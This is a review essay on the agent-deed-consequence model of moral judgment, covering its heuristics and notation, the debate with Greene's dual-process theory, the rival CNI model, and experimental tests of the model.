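# Commentaries on and Critiques of Dubljević and Racine's Agent-Deed-Consequence Model of Moral Judgment

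## What the 2014 article proposed

The agent-deed-consequence (ADC) model is a theory in moral psychology about how people make quick judgments of right and wrong. Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine, then both in the neuroethics research unit of the Institut de recherches cliniques de Montréal (IRCM), proposed it in *The ADC of moral judgment* (2014), published in AJOB Neuroscience. They argued that anyone who judges a situation separately evaluates the agent (A, the person who acted), the deed (D, what that person did) and the consequences (C, what came of it). In the model, each evaluation is either good or bad, and the mind quickly combines them into one verdict.

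The journal ran the paper as a "target article" for open peer commentary, a format in which one long article appears with short responses from other researchers. The related American Journal of Bioethics describes its own procedure in *Open Peer Commentary calls*. Prospective commentators propose an idea in two to four sentences, and those the editors select have two to three weeks to write a piece, which the editors review themselves.

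### What the model is meant to explain

For decades, most moral psychologists followed Lawrence Kohlberg, who saw moral judgment as deliberate, effortful reasoning. Dubljević (2015), in *An interesting time for the study of moral judgment and cognition*, describes how this view lost support. Experiments on priming and framing, in which small changes of context or wording shift people's answers, suggested that much moral judgment is automatic. People also reach moral verdicts immediately and then struggle to give reasons for them, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.

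Jonathan Haidt defined a moral intuition as "the sudden appearance in consciousness of a moral judgment", with a feeling of good or bad but no awareness of the steps behind it. In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) start from that definition and ask where the judgment comes from. Haidt's early answer was emotion. In Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, emotion competes with calculation. Dubljević and Racine sided with researchers who think moral judgment is intuitive without necessarily being emotional, and they tried to explain the hidden steps. The "black box" in the 2014 article's subtitle is what happens between perceiving a situation and becoming aware of a verdict.

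### Three theories and three components

The parts of the model come from moral philosophy. Virtue ethicists judge conduct by the character of the person acting, asking what a brave, honest or kind person would do. Deontologists hold that duty requires some actions and forbids others, largely regardless of the results. Consequentialists judge an action by the balance of harm and benefit that follows.

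Dubljević and Racine treat these theories, which philosophers usually see as rivals, as partial descriptions of how ordinary people make moral judgments. Virtue ethicists build a whole theory on the evaluation of the agent, deontologists on that of the deed, and consequentialists on that of the consequences. This would explain why each theory sounds right in some cases and absurd in others. As an example of the absurd cases, Sattler, Dubljević and Racine (2023), in *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, give a ban on lying so strict that nobody could lie even to save all humanity. Their account would also explain why people who have never read philosophy make judgments that match the precepts of all three theories.

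The agent component is less clearly defined than the other two. Dubljević and Racine tied it to virtues and vices in 2014, while the 2018 paper puts both character and intentions under A. Character and intentions can conflict, as when a man with a long record of cruelty means well on one occasion, and the model has only one component for both.

### From cue to judgment

The mechanism is unconscious and starts with a cue, a morally relevant detail of the situation such as a lie, a threat or an injury. The cue triggers a heuristic, a simple procedure that replaces a harder calculation and usually gives a good enough answer.

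The heuristics in the ADC model work by attribute substitution, an idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick. In their definition, quoted by Nadurak (2022) in *Moral Heuristics and Two Types of Information Processing*, someone who wants to assess one property of a thing (the target attribute) instead assesses another "which comes more readily to mind" (the heuristic attribute). One of their examples is a voter who rates candidates solely by their stand on a single issue. That voter may do it on purpose, but in the ADC model the substitution is unconscious. The target attribute in the model is how much blame or praise somebody deserves. This is hard to work out, so people answer easier questions about whether the person is good, whether the act is the sort of thing one may do, and whether it turned out well.

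Dubljević and Racine name a process for each of these questions and call the set REACT, for role-model entity, action analysis and consequence tallying. Role-model entity deals with the agent's virtues and vices, and its name suggests a comparison with a stored picture of a good or bad person. Action analysis sorts the deed as right or wrong, and consequence tallying weighs the outcomes. Each process produces a positive or negative valence. The three run at the same time, and their results combine into an intuitive judgment quickly enough to guide a hurried decision. Dubljević and colleagues add in the 2018 paper that conscious reasoning can check and correct the judgment afterwards.

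Dubljević and Racine's companion piece from the same autumn, *A single cognitive heuristic process meets the complexity of domain-specific moral heuristics* (2014), shows why they wanted separate processes. It responds to a proposal for one general-purpose process, the "inherence heuristic". They granted that this heuristic offers modest insights into moral reasoning, but thought it too formal and general to capture how people think about morality. They placed it within a web of more specialized heuristics, some for agents, some for actions and some for consequences.

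Nadurak (2018), in *Two Types of Heuristics in Moral Decision Making*, questions whether all moral heuristics involve attribute substitution. He takes three conditions for it from Kahneman and Frederick: the target attribute is hard to access, a related attribute is easy to access, and the person does not reject the substitution on conscious reflection. A person who could lie, remembers the rule "don't lie" and refrains has asked whether this would be a lie and answered that question, so Nadurak sees no substitution. He reserves the term for people who rely on something they would not, on reflection, accept as a moral reason, such as what everybody else does or how the act makes them feel.

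Nadurak was criticizing earlier work on moral heuristics, not the ADC model, but his point also applies to the model. He lists motives, rules and outcomes among the things most people accept as moral reasons. By his standard, then, the ADC model describes people simplifying a moral question rather than substituting another one. This change of label would leave the model's three components intact, but it would weaken the link to Kahneman and Frederick's account of how intuitions arise. The 2014 article bases its explanation on that link.

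### The notation, and a lie to a killer

The authors write the model's verdicts as short formulas, with a plus or minus after each letter and MJ for the moral judgment. If all three components are positive, so is the judgment; if all three are negative, it is negative. The mixed cases are where the model has to earn its keep, and the authors keep returning to this one:

[A+] [D-] [C+] = [MJ+]

Suppose a killer asks someone where his intended victim is hiding, and the person knows the answer but lies. Role-model entity gives a plus because the liar is trying to protect someone. Action analysis gives a minus because the person lied, and consequence tallying gives a plus because the victim lives. The two pluses outweigh the minus, so the lie strikes people as acceptable.

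Dubljević and colleagues use the case to show how flexible moral judgment is. Most people, when asked, will confidently say that lying is wrong, yet most of them will accept this lie, if reluctantly. In the formula, the deed keeps its minus even though the overall verdict is positive, so the lie remains a wrong that other things outweigh. This explains the reluctance better than a theory on which lying to killers is simply permitted.

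The 2014 article uses a harder, real example. In October 2002 the Frankfurt police were holding a man they suspected of kidnapping a banker's eleven-year-old son. They had arrested him as he tried to take the ransom, but he denied knowing where the boy was. The officer in charge threatened him with serious pain. The suspect then revealed where the boy was, but the boy was already dead. Dubljević codes the officer as virtuous, the threat of torture as wrong and the consequences as unclear, which gives [A+] [D-] [C?] = [MJ?]. Because the evaluations of the agent and the deed conflict, the intuitive verdict depends on the consequences. It becomes clearly positive if the suspect is guilty and the threat saves a life, and negative if he is innocent and the child dies as well.

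The coding can be disputed, because the formula combines signs that someone must first assign. In the IRCM press release *How do we make moral judgements?* (2014), Dubljević explains that the outcome was neither overwhelmingly good nor bad, since the suspect was indeed guilty but the child had already died. Someone else might treat the child's death as decisive and code the consequence as bad, which would change the question mark to a minus.

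The authors' introductions to the notation together cover six of the eight combinations. Of the examples below, the pond, the rescue by force and the sadist come from Sattler and colleagues, the dutiful person of poor character comes from Dubljević and colleagues, and the altered Frankfurt case comes from Dubljević's 2015 essay.

| Situation | Formula |
|---|---|
| A courageous woman jumps into a pond and saves a drowning baby | [A+] [D+] [C+] = [MJ+] |
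| She jumps in, but the baby drowns | [A+] [D+] [C-] = [MJ+] |
| A courageous woman attacks someone who is drowning a baby, and saves it | [A+] [D-] [C+] = [MJ+] |
| A person of poor character does what duty demands, with good results | [A-] [D+] [C+] = [MJ+] |
| A virtuous officer threatens torture; the suspect is innocent and the child dies | [A+] [D-] [C-] = [MJ-] |
| A sadist attacks a woman, and she dies | [A-] [D-] [C-] = [MJ-] |

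Every row fits a simple majority vote among the components, but Dubljević and Racine do not commit to that rule. For mixed cases, they tend to write that people "may be more likely" to excuse the bad component. As late as 2023, Sattler and colleagues treated it as an open question whether people simply add up the components or weight them differently depending on the situation.

Suppose that in the lying case the killer finds his victim anyway. The signs are now [A+] [D-] [C-], the same as in the altered Frankfurt case, so a majority vote of the signs would condemn the person who lied, though hardly anyone would. Lying to a murderer is a much smaller wrong than threatening torture, but both get the same minus sign. The model needs weights to judge the failed lie correctly, and the notation has no place for them.

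### What the authors wanted from the model

Dubljević and Racine had several ambitions for the model. They are worth keeping apart, because a critic can reject one and accept the others.

The model's most basic aim is to explain moral intuitions by describing the unconscious processes that lead from a cue to a judgment. It claims that these processes are three heuristics that run in parallel. This is a descriptive claim, so evidence about how people judge can count against it. In 2015, Dubljević wrote that the evidence had gone against Haidt's emotional model and left Greene's in doubt. But he considered moral foundations theory and universal moral grammar still viable, and thought it would be premature to call his own model obviously true or better than these.

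Racine made a larger claim in the IRCM release. He and Dubljević had reviewed fifteen years of experiments, including brain-imaging studies, and he said that no earlier theory could "fully make sense" of the many studies of moral judgment. The model was meant to unify findings that other researchers had already collected, often with other theories in mind. This is easier than making a correct prediction, because a model with three components, each of which can be positive or negative, and no fixed rule for combining them will fit a great many existing results. The authors came close to conceding this in 2018, when they described the earlier support for the model as indirect and after the fact, and gave that as a reason to run their own experiments.

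Dubljević and Racine also hoped the model would be of practical help in "deadlocked" disputes, in which people have strong, opposed intuitions and cannot agree. Racine's examples were abortion and drugs that enhance cognition. In the Frankfurt case, one camp in Germany stressed the uncertainty of the man's guilt and the precedent of torture in police work, while the other stressed the chance to save a child. The notation could let each side see which component the other is looking at. In 2015 Dubljević called this "normative guidance", meaning help with how people ought to judge. In *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), he went further and proposed the model as a basis for the decisions of self-driving cars.

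Abortion looks like a less promising case. As Racine describes the dispute, some people view abortion as murder and others as a basic right. Both descriptions concern the deed, so dividing the dispute into agent, deed and consequences would put nearly all of it under D, and the two sides would still disagree about whether to mark the deed plus or minus.

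## The 2014 commentaries and the dispute with dual-process theory

AJOB Neuroscience published Białek, Terbeck and Handley's *Cognitive Psychological Support for the ADC Model of Moral Judgment* (2014) directly after the target article. The title suggests a supportive commentary, and Dubljević and colleagues later cited the three-page piece as their example of early, indirect support for the model.

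It is uncertain whether Dubljević and Racine formally answered their commentators. Dubljević's *Curriculum Vitae* lists replies to commentaries on two of his other articles, one about regulating stimulants and one about autonomy, but none for the ADC article. The missing entry is weak evidence that they never replied, and his reply on autonomy came out three years after the article it defended. Their companion piece on the inherence heuristic is not a reply, because it is a commentary on other researchers' work.

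Dubljević's dispute with dual-process theory concerns the model's consequence component, and whether people weigh consequences by quick intuition or by deliberate reasoning.

### Greene's two modes

Joshua Greene developed his dual-process theory to explain why people judge two similar stories differently. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody presses a button that diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Most people approve of pressing the button. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge onto the track, and most people disapprove. One person dies to save five in both stories, so the number of deaths can't explain the difference.

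Greene and his colleagues proposed that the thought of pushing someone sets off a fast emotional response, while the thought of pressing the button leaves people able to compare the number of lives at stake. Bammel (2024), in *Greene's dual-process moral psychology and the modularity of mind*, describes how they tested this in 2001 and 2004. They scanned people's brains during "personal" dilemmas, which resemble the footbridge, and "impersonal" ones, which resemble the button. Brain areas that researchers associate with emotion were more active in the personal dilemmas, and those associated with working memory were more active in the impersonal ones. People also took longer to approve of the harm than to reject it in the personal dilemmas, but not in the impersonal ones.

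Greene compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and usually good enough. The manual mode is slower and more flexible, but it cannot work without the automatic settings. He argues that characteristically deontological verdicts (don't push) come mainly from the automatic settings, and characteristically consequentialist ones (save the five) mainly from the manual mode. Psychologists in this debate usually call the consequentialist verdicts "utilitarian".

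Dubljević and Racine reject that connection. In the ADC model, people tally consequences just as quickly and unconsciously as they classify deeds. They also evaluate the agent, and Greene's theory has no separate process for that.

### Children, psychopaths and drinkers

In his 2015 essay, Dubljević argued against dual-process theory by examining who gives utilitarian answers. If these answers depend on abstract reasoning, they should come from people whose reasoning is intact. The studies he cites instead link them to Machiavellian and psychopathic traits, anger, lowered serotonin, frontotemporal dementia and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that contributes to emotional responses. He thought the most damning evidence was a 2015 study in which people with higher blood alcohol levels gave more utilitarian answers. He also pointed to children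 aged four to ten, who attend more to outcomes than to intentions, although he held that abstract thought develops only after age twelve. He concluded that impaired social cognition explains utilitarian answers better than intact reasoning does.

This evidence is uneven because the finding about children sets outcomes (C) against intentions (A), while the footbridge case sets outcomes against the deed (D). If a child blames a clumsy friend more for breaking ten cups than for breaking one, that does not show that the child would be willing to kill one person to save five.

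The clinical findings are mostly what Greene would expect. If an emotional response normally stops people from harming one person to save several, then anything that weakens that response, as psychopathy and brain damage could, will lead them to decide by the number of lives saved. These findings are a problem for anyone who takes utilitarian answers as a sign of superior reasoning, but they are compatible with dual-process theory. The alcohol finding is harder for Greene to explain, because alcohol should dull calculation as well as feeling. However, the finding is a correlation, and people who are fairly drunk can still compare five lives with one.

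Dubljević's essay lists in its references, but does not discuss, a study that may be a bigger problem for Greene's theory. In 2013 Terbeck, who later co-wrote the friendly commentary, reported with colleagues that beta blockers, which dampen bodily arousal, reduced utilitarian judgment. If arousal makes people refuse to harm one person to save several, the drugs should have made them more utilitarian.

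Dubljević returned to the subject in a 2017 book chapter, asking in its title whether neuroethicists should now give up the "strong interpretation" of the dual-process model. That wording leaves room for a weaker interpretation. Dubljević and colleagues later cited the chapter when they complained that much experimental work on morality was designed to prove one ethical theory correct and undermine the others.

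De Neys (2020) makes a related complaint in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, warning against concluding that utilitarian judgments are correct because they come from deliberate thinking. He disputes both that deliberate thinking is the mark of a correct answer and that utilitarian judgments result from it. He is criticizing dual-process theory, and his argument helps the ADC model only indirectly, by removing a reason to treat the tallying of consequences as slow.

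Lozano, in *Beyond the dualistic model of moral judgement*, discusses the ADC model and sides with it against the dualism of intuition and reason. He argues that it is inaccurate to identify deontology with intuition because Immanuel Kant, the most famous deontologist, based his ethics on reason. He proposes Kant's idea of respect as a normative foundation for the model. But he also denies that Kant ignored the agent's character or the consequences, whereas Dubljević and Racine treat deontology as the theory of the deed. If Lozano is right about Kant, their matching of the model's three components to three schools of ethics relies partly on an oversimplified account of deontology.

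### What Greene conceded, and what he kept

The weakest part of Greene's theory was its evidence from response times. Christensen and Gomila (2026) review the problem, which they had worked on for over a decade, in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*. Greene's original dilemmas differed not only in personal contact but also in whether the harm was avoidable, whether the person acting stood to benefit, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. When another team reanalysed the data in 2009 and removed poorly constructed dilemmas, the key difference in response times between personal and impersonal cases disappeared.

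Christensen, Gomila and their colleagues therefore wrote a new set of dilemmas that controlled for these factors. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether they would carry out the harmful act, and the researchers timed them. Participants responded faster when their ratings were near either end of the scale than when they were near the middle. A firm yes was as fast as a firm no in both personal and impersonal dilemmas. On Greene's account, a yes in a personal dilemma should have taken longer.

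In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow*, a commentary on a later article by De Neys, Greene (2023) accepted much of this. He wrote that he had long thought of his two processes as fast and slow, and that De Neys had made a compelling case against this. He acknowledged growing evidence that utilitarian responses are not slower, while noting that some studies had found that they are. But he rejected the idea that moral dilemmas merely produce two competing intuitions of the same sort.

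Greene's main evidence comes from patients with brain damage. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are far more likely than others to give utilitarian answers, and their skin conductance shows weakened emotional responses. Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, or to the basolateral amygdala, which helps guide behaviour towards goals, strongly favour non-utilitarian answers. Greene notes that one study of the hippocampus had conflicting results, but he argues that the overall pattern would be hard to explain if the same process produced both kinds of answer.

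Greene describes the difference with a distinction from research on learning. "Model-free" judgment uses a value that past experience has attached directly to an action, so pushing simply feels wrong. "Model-based" judgment uses a representation of what an action will cause and how good or bad the results will be. In his revised theory, both responses can come to mind quickly, and further processing then selects between them. He still regards the utilitarian response as more rational. Resistance to pushing depends on physical details, such as whether the person uses their hands or a switch. People do not notice that they rely on these details and cannot easily defend doing so. Utilitarian judgments correlate with plainly rational judgments outside morality.

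Greene does not mention the ADC model, but his revision brings him closer to it. He now proposes a quick evaluation of the action, a quick evaluation of the outcomes, and a step that combines them. The two evaluations look a lot like the ADC model's deed and consequence components. Both sides also rely on patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, who were part of Dubljević's case against dual-process theory in 2015 and are among Greene's best evidence for it in 2023. In 2018, Dubljević and colleagues described people with frontal lobe disease as judging by only some of the morally relevant features, notably consequences. That description assumes, as Greene does, that brain damage can impair one kind of evaluation and spare another.

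Bammel criticizes that inference. Researchers speak of a double dissociation when damage to one brain area impairs one ability and spares a second, while damage to another area does the reverse. Bammel argues that Greene also relies on the modularity of mind, the assumption that the brain contains separate units, each with its own location and job, that work largely independently. Researchers who treat the brain as a dynamical system reject this assumption and describe one interconnected system in which specialized networks form and change over time. If they are right, Greene may still find relative differences between kinds of moral judgment, but not two independent processes. Bammel does not try to settle which view is correct.

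Bammel is criticising Greene, and his objection applies less to the ADC model. He accepts that someone can hold a dual-process theory of behaviour without assuming brain modules, and cites the work of Kahneman and Frederick, from whom Dubljević and Racine took their account of heuristics. The ADC model therefore does not need brain modules as long as its three processes are steps in thinking. Bammel's objection applies only when the model's defenders cite brain damage as evidence that its components are separate.

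### Does the model need Greene to be wrong?

"Dual-process theory" can refer to two claims. The general one is that some thinking is automatic and some is controlled, and that controlled thinking can check the automatic kind. In a passage that Nadurak quotes, Kahneman and Frederick describe an automatic system that "quickly proposes intuitive answers" and a controlled one that may endorse, correct or override them. The ADC model has the same structure, in that three heuristics supply a verdict and conscious reasoning may monitor and correct it. The ADC model is therefore a dual-process theory in this general sense, and it would be false too if all such theories were false.

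The model conflicts only with Greene's more specific claim about which verdicts come from which process. It is compatible with the evaluation of deeds being more emotional than the evaluation of consequences, because it already assigns them to separate heuristics. Since 2023, the remaining conflict has been over awareness rather than speed. Greene says the utilitarian response rests on an "explicit understanding" of costs and benefits, even when it takes little deliberation, whereas Dubljević and Racine hold that people tally consequences without being aware of it. Someone who thinks "five is more than one" and answers within two seconds is fast enough for either theory, but has tallied the consequences consciously.

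Dubljević and Racine could respond by dropping the requirement that the heuristics be unconscious. Nadurak argues that heuristics need not be unconscious, and names the 2014 article among works that treat moral heuristics as intuitions. He defines a heuristic as a method that reduces the effort of a decision, and people can use such a method deliberately. In one example, a new pupil facing a hard moral choice remembers his father's advice to do as the respected students do. At first he has to work out who those students are, but after enough repetition he copies them without thinking, so the same heuristic has become automatic. In another example, a mother automatically feels the urge to help her growing child, but has taught herself to deliberately ask first whether the child wants help.

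Agents, deeds and consequences could work the same way. A nurse might ask herself step by step whether withholding a diagnosis counts as a lie, and years later simply see it as one. This version of the model is more plausible and would accommodate Greene's explicit counting of lives, but it explains less. Dubljević and Racine set out in 2014 to uncover hidden steps, and if people can take those steps knowingly, the three components become a list of what people consider when they judge. In 2018, Dubljević and colleagues had already loosened the requirement that the steps be hidden, when they wrote of the "conscious or unconscious evaluations" that a situation might trigger.

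### Conflict and emotion

Christensen and Gomila discuss the ADC model by name. They open with the same Frankfurt kidnapping that Dubljević and Racine used in 2014 but describe it in more detail. One officer, Wolfgang Daschner, ordered the threat, and another, Ortwin Ennigkeit, delivered it. The boy had been dead since the day of the kidnapping. A court later found both officers guilty. According to Christensen and Gomila, the police deliberated for a long time before deciding, because their wish to save the child conflicted with the wrongness of the threat.

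Christensen and Gomila conclude from cases like this and from their timing data that conflict triggers moral reasoning. When a situation clearly favors one judgment, people judge quickly, whatever that judgment is. When its features favor different judgments, they take longer. Christensen and Gomila read long response times as a sign of difficulty in choosing, rather than of reasoning about consequences, as Greene did.

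This fits the ADC model rather well. Dubljević and Racine said that conscious processes might correct an intuitive judgment but did not say when, and conflict among the components is an obvious candidate for the trigger. The model would then also predict how long judgments take. People should be quickest when the three signs agree and slower when they are mixed, so the lie to the killer should take longer to judge than the rescue of the drowning baby.

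Christensen and Gomila nevertheless reject the model as it stands. They consider it a reasonable response to the finding that both kinds of verdict can be quick, but object that it "overlooks the affective involvement in moral judgment". They agree with Greene that emotion plays a role, but think he was wrong to oppose it to reason. In their account, judgment depends on how arousing a situation is, whether the emotions it triggers push people to approach or withdraw, how people have learned to interpret such situations, and perhaps the state of the body.

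The bodily part of this relies on a study in which people memorizing seven digits tended to choose chocolate cake over fruit salad, while people memorizing two digits tended to choose the salad. Christensen and Gomila suggest that the harder task raised the body's need for glucose, but this is a guess, and the study examined dessert choices rather than moral judgments.

Their evidence on emotion is better. In their data, the more arousing a dilemma was, the more deontological the answers were. This is a correlation across dilemmas, so people might be aroused because they see the deed as wrong, and the arousal might not cause the verdict. Ugazio and colleagues avoided that problem in a 2012 experiment by inducing the emotions. Disgust made people less willing to do harm, and anger made them more willing. The result also counts against Greene's original theory, since emotion pushed people towards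 both kinds of answer.

Dubljević had an argument against making emotion central to moral judgment. His 2015 essay described an experiment in which American participants read about torture. They were emotionally stirred when the victim was an American soldier but not when he was a Sri Lankan soldier, yet they judged the torture about equally wrong. This shows that people can condemn an act without strong feeling, but not that feeling makes no difference when it is present. Dubljević himself used the study only to refute the crude view that moral judgment is nothing but emotion.

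Ugazio's result is harder for the ADC model to explain. If anger changes a verdict while the agent, the deed and the consequences in the story stay the same, something outside the three components has affected the judgment. Because the model has no rule for weighting the components, Dubljević and Racine could say that anger makes people weigh the deed less and the consequences more, but they could just as easily have said the reverse if anger had made people more deontological.

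## Whether the three components are new and whether experiments support them

Dubljević and Racine were not the first to divide moral judgment into three parts. Their later papers credit the philosopher John Dewey, author of the essay "Three Independent Factors in Morals". In *Moral Judgment and Deontology*, published the same year as the target article, May (2014) called it a traditional idea that people assess the agent's intentions and the nature of the act as well as the consequences. Since the three components are old, anything new in the ADC model must lie in how it defines them or in its claim that three fast heuristics evaluate them in parallel.

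### Earlier experiments with similar ingredients

May wrote about moral rules rather than the ADC model, and the closest earlier experiments also had other aims. *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments* (Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues, 2006) reports brain scans taken while 24 people read short dilemmas, most of them about killing some people to save others. The dilemmas varied in how many people would die, whether the deaths would result from action or inaction, and whether the harm was an intended means or a foreseen side effect. Participants said whether the act was wrong and whether they would do it.

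Participants said they would act only 9% of the time when acting and not acting would kill the same number of people, but 31% of the time when acting would kill fewer. Both the consequences and the difference between acting and not acting therefore influenced them. Brain areas linked to emotion were also more active when harm was intended than when it was unintended. The researchers concluded that distinguishable brain systems support different kinds of moral judgment, though they had few participants and did not correct for multiple comparisons across the whole brain.

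Of the study's three factors, consequences, action and intention, only the first closely matches a component of the ADC model. "Action" meant doing something rather than nothing, whereas the model's deed component concerns whether the deed is right or wrong. "Intention", the nearest factor to the agent component, meant using somebody's death as a means. That reveals little about whether the person is kind or cruel, so the study did not test character.

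Other psychologists have compared how intentions and outcomes affect moral judgment. In a 2007 experiment that May describes, Liane Young and colleagues wrote four versions of a story in which Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. The versions differed in whether she believed the powder was sugar or poison and in which it actually was. People mostly condemned Grace when she believed it was poison, even if the friend lived, and mostly excused her when she believed it was sugar, even if the friend died.

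Cushman (2015), in *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality*, thinks this design is too simple, because Grace's belief matters only through what it leads her to do. He divides intentional action into mental states, actions and consequences, which again makes three elements. He also argues that people make several kinds of moral judgment, each drawing on different elements. For example, someone who has spent years hoping an elderly neighbour will have a heart attack has a bad character but has done nothing wrong. Judgments of wrongness depend on the action and the mental states behind it, while judgments about punishment also depend on the consequences.

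This would complicate the ADC model, which has a single output, moral judgment. If Cushman is right, consequences should matter more when people decide on a punishment than when they decide whether the act was wrong, even if the story stays the same.

### The CNI model

The CNI model is a more mathematical rival to the ADC model. Researchers use it to estimate three quantities from people's answers: sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Answers to the standard trolley problem don't separate these. Someone who approves of pulling the lever may care about saving five lives, or may simply favour acting and would pull it even to save only one. Dale and Gawronski (2022), in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, use the CNI model to criticize Greene's dual-process theory.

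To separate them, researchers use four kinds of dilemma. A norm either forbids or requires an action, and the action's benefits are either greater or smaller than its costs. When a norm forbids the action but its benefits are greater, the model gives the probability that a person chooses to act as

C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose C is 0.2, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6. Consequences determine 20% of answers, all in favour of acting. Of the remaining 80%, half follow the norm and reject the action. The other half follow the general preference, which favours acting 40% of the time. The share of answers in favour of acting is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 36%.

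Researchers can then test which quantity changes when they alter the conditions. In two studies by Dale and Gawronski, people judged dilemmas while also doing a distracting mental task. The distraction increased the preference for inaction but did not change sensitivity to consequences. This result is a problem for Greene's original theory and fits the ADC model, in which people tally consequences without effort.

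Unlike the ADC model, the CNI model does not include the agent's character, but it does include a preference for inaction. Dale and Gawronski stress that the CNI model describes patterns of answers without making assumptions about the mental processes that produce them, whereas the ADC model is intended to describe those processes.

The ADC model adds character as a factor alongside the deed and the consequences, and a claim about mechanism. The first addition is modest, and it becomes smaller whenever Dubljević and Racine use "agent" to mean intentions, which psychologists had already studied at length.

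### The 2018 experiments

Dubljević and colleagues ran the first direct tests of the model, and varied all three components at once. They began with seven vignettes, but dropped one that expert reviewers found implausible and two that volunteers found confusing in interviews. They then asked people recruited through philosophy networks to rate the agent, the deed or the consequences in the remaining four, to check that the "bad" version of each component seemed worse. They dropped two more vignettes that failed this manipulation check.

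In one of the two that survived, a man steps on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either loyal to his wife or cheating on her (A). He either tells her about the doctor's suspicion or lies (D). Two weeks later, either he turns out to be healthy or he is ill and his wife has the first symptoms (C).

In the other, an armed jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect innocent people or to keep the stolen jewels (A). He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck (D), and the other passengers and the pilot either survive or die (C). The authors call the syphilis story "low-stakes" and the airplane story "high-stakes".

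In the first experiment, 525 people recruited online read all eight versions of the syphilis story and rated how morally acceptable the man's conduct was, from 1 to 10. Telling the truth raised the rating by 4.44 points on average, having been faithful by 1.86, and the good outcome by 0.55. The effects also depended on one another. Honesty raised the rating by about 1.2 points more if the man had been faithful, and the outcome made no difference if he had cheated but told the truth.

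People who read eight versions of one story can easily see what the researchers are changing, so in the second experiment, 786 new participants read just one version of each story. In the syphilis story, the deed still had the largest effect (4.17 points), followed by the agent (2.05) and the consequences (1.21). Fidelity no longer mattered if the man lied and his wife fell ill.

In the airplane story, the consequences mattered most. Survival raised the rating by 2.93 points, while calming the thief raised it by 1.46 and the good motive raised it by 0.50. The motive made a clear difference only when the instructor crippled the thief and everyone died. Dubljević and colleagues concluded that no component is always the strongest and that the strength of each depends on the situation.

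They also tested whether people who care more about virtue, duty or outcomes give more weight to the matching component. Of the 18 combinations they tested across the two stories, three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. In the clearest result, people who cared about outcomes reacted more strongly to whether the passengers lived, as expected. But people who cared about duty did too, which is odd if duty is supposed to direct attention to the deed. The authors advised caution.

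### Amphetamines and yellow lights

Sattler and colleagues tested the model on 1,349 employed people from a representative German panel. Each read about Alexandra, who is known as either lazy or dedicated. She prepares for a group project by reading the relevant documents or by taking a small dose of illegal amphetamine, and her group's ideas turn out better or worse than those of other groups. All three components affected moral judgment on average. The effect was 1.17 standard deviations for the deed, 0.42 for the consequences and 0.16 for the agent.

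When Alexandra took the drug, neither her dedication nor the group's success made a detectable difference, an awkward result that the averages don't show. Sattler and colleagues had introduced the model with a woman whose good character and good results excuse an attack. They had asked whether less dramatic intentions and results could also excuse a wrong, but they found no sign of this in Alexandra's story.

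The weights also changed with the question. When participants said whether they would want to work with Alexandra, the effect of the consequences rose to 0.66 and that of the deed fell to 0.90. This fits Cushman's view that people use different information to answer different moral questions, although he was not writing about cooperation at work.

Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, surveyed 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy about everyday driving. In one story, a caring or abusive parent is late for the school run and either stops at a yellow light or speeds up. The child then arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. All three components again had effects, and the deed had the strongest. In the other story, a man drives his disabled mother's cat to the animal hospital. The components explained almost none of the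 variation in people's answers to this story, and the researchers dropped it from their later analyses.

They had also predicted that virtue ethicists, deontologists and utilitarians would weigh the components differently, but found no sign of this. They took this as encouraging evidence that people share intuitions about traffic whatever theory they hold. Another possible explanation is that they sorted the philosophers badly. A computer grouped participants by their questionnaire answers, and the group labelled virtue ethicists agreed strongly with everything, even scoring higher on the utilitarian items than the group labelled utilitarians.

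A larger follow-up gave the model less support. Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026), in *Goodness behind a wheel*, gave slightly adapted versions of the two driving stories to 457 professional ethicists. About half read the stories, and the rest watched them as video clips. The researchers had predicted that all three components would matter in both formats. Overall, obeying traffic rules had no detectable effect. Readers rated drivers who broke the rules 1.37 points higher than drivers who obeyed them, the opposite of what the model predicts. Among viewers, obeying the rules improved ratings, but whether there was a collision made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that readers may have seen the violations as minor or justified, but they could not test this with their design.

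Their second study used immersive video with 146 students. Character again had a strong, consistent effect, while the effects of rules and outcomes were less reliable. The researchers left out the versions in which all three components were good or all three were bad, the two cases where the model predicts a definite verdict.

The table shows how many points the good version of each component added on the ten-point scale.

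| Study | Story | People | Agent | Deed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubljević and colleagues | Syphilis, all versions | 525 | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Dubljević and colleagues | Syphilis, one version each | 786 | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Dubljević and colleagues | Airplane | 786 | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |
| Sattler and colleagues | Workplace | 1,349 | 0.51 | 3.14 | 1.27 |
| Pflanzer and colleagues | Driving, text | 274 | 2.07 | 2.73 | 1.08 |
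| Cecchini and colleagues | Driving, text | 231 | 1.06 | −1.37 | 1.97 |
| Cecchini and colleagues | Driving, video | 226 | 3.72 | 1.66 | 0.13 |

Two of these figures are inferred. Pflanzer and colleagues omit the number for the agent, but their test statistic implies 2.07. A mean and a standard deviation for the bad consequences seem to be swapped in the workplace paper, and 1.27 is the difference that fits its other numbers.

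Dubljević is an author of all four papers. A limited search found no test of the model by researchers independent of him and Racine. The 2018 and 2023 teams made their data available, so independent researchers could start there.

### What three effects can show

These experiments are good evidence against any theory that people attend only to character, only to deeds or only to consequences, but few psychologists hold such a theory. The results are much harder to use as support for the ADC model over a rival that also allows several factors to matter.

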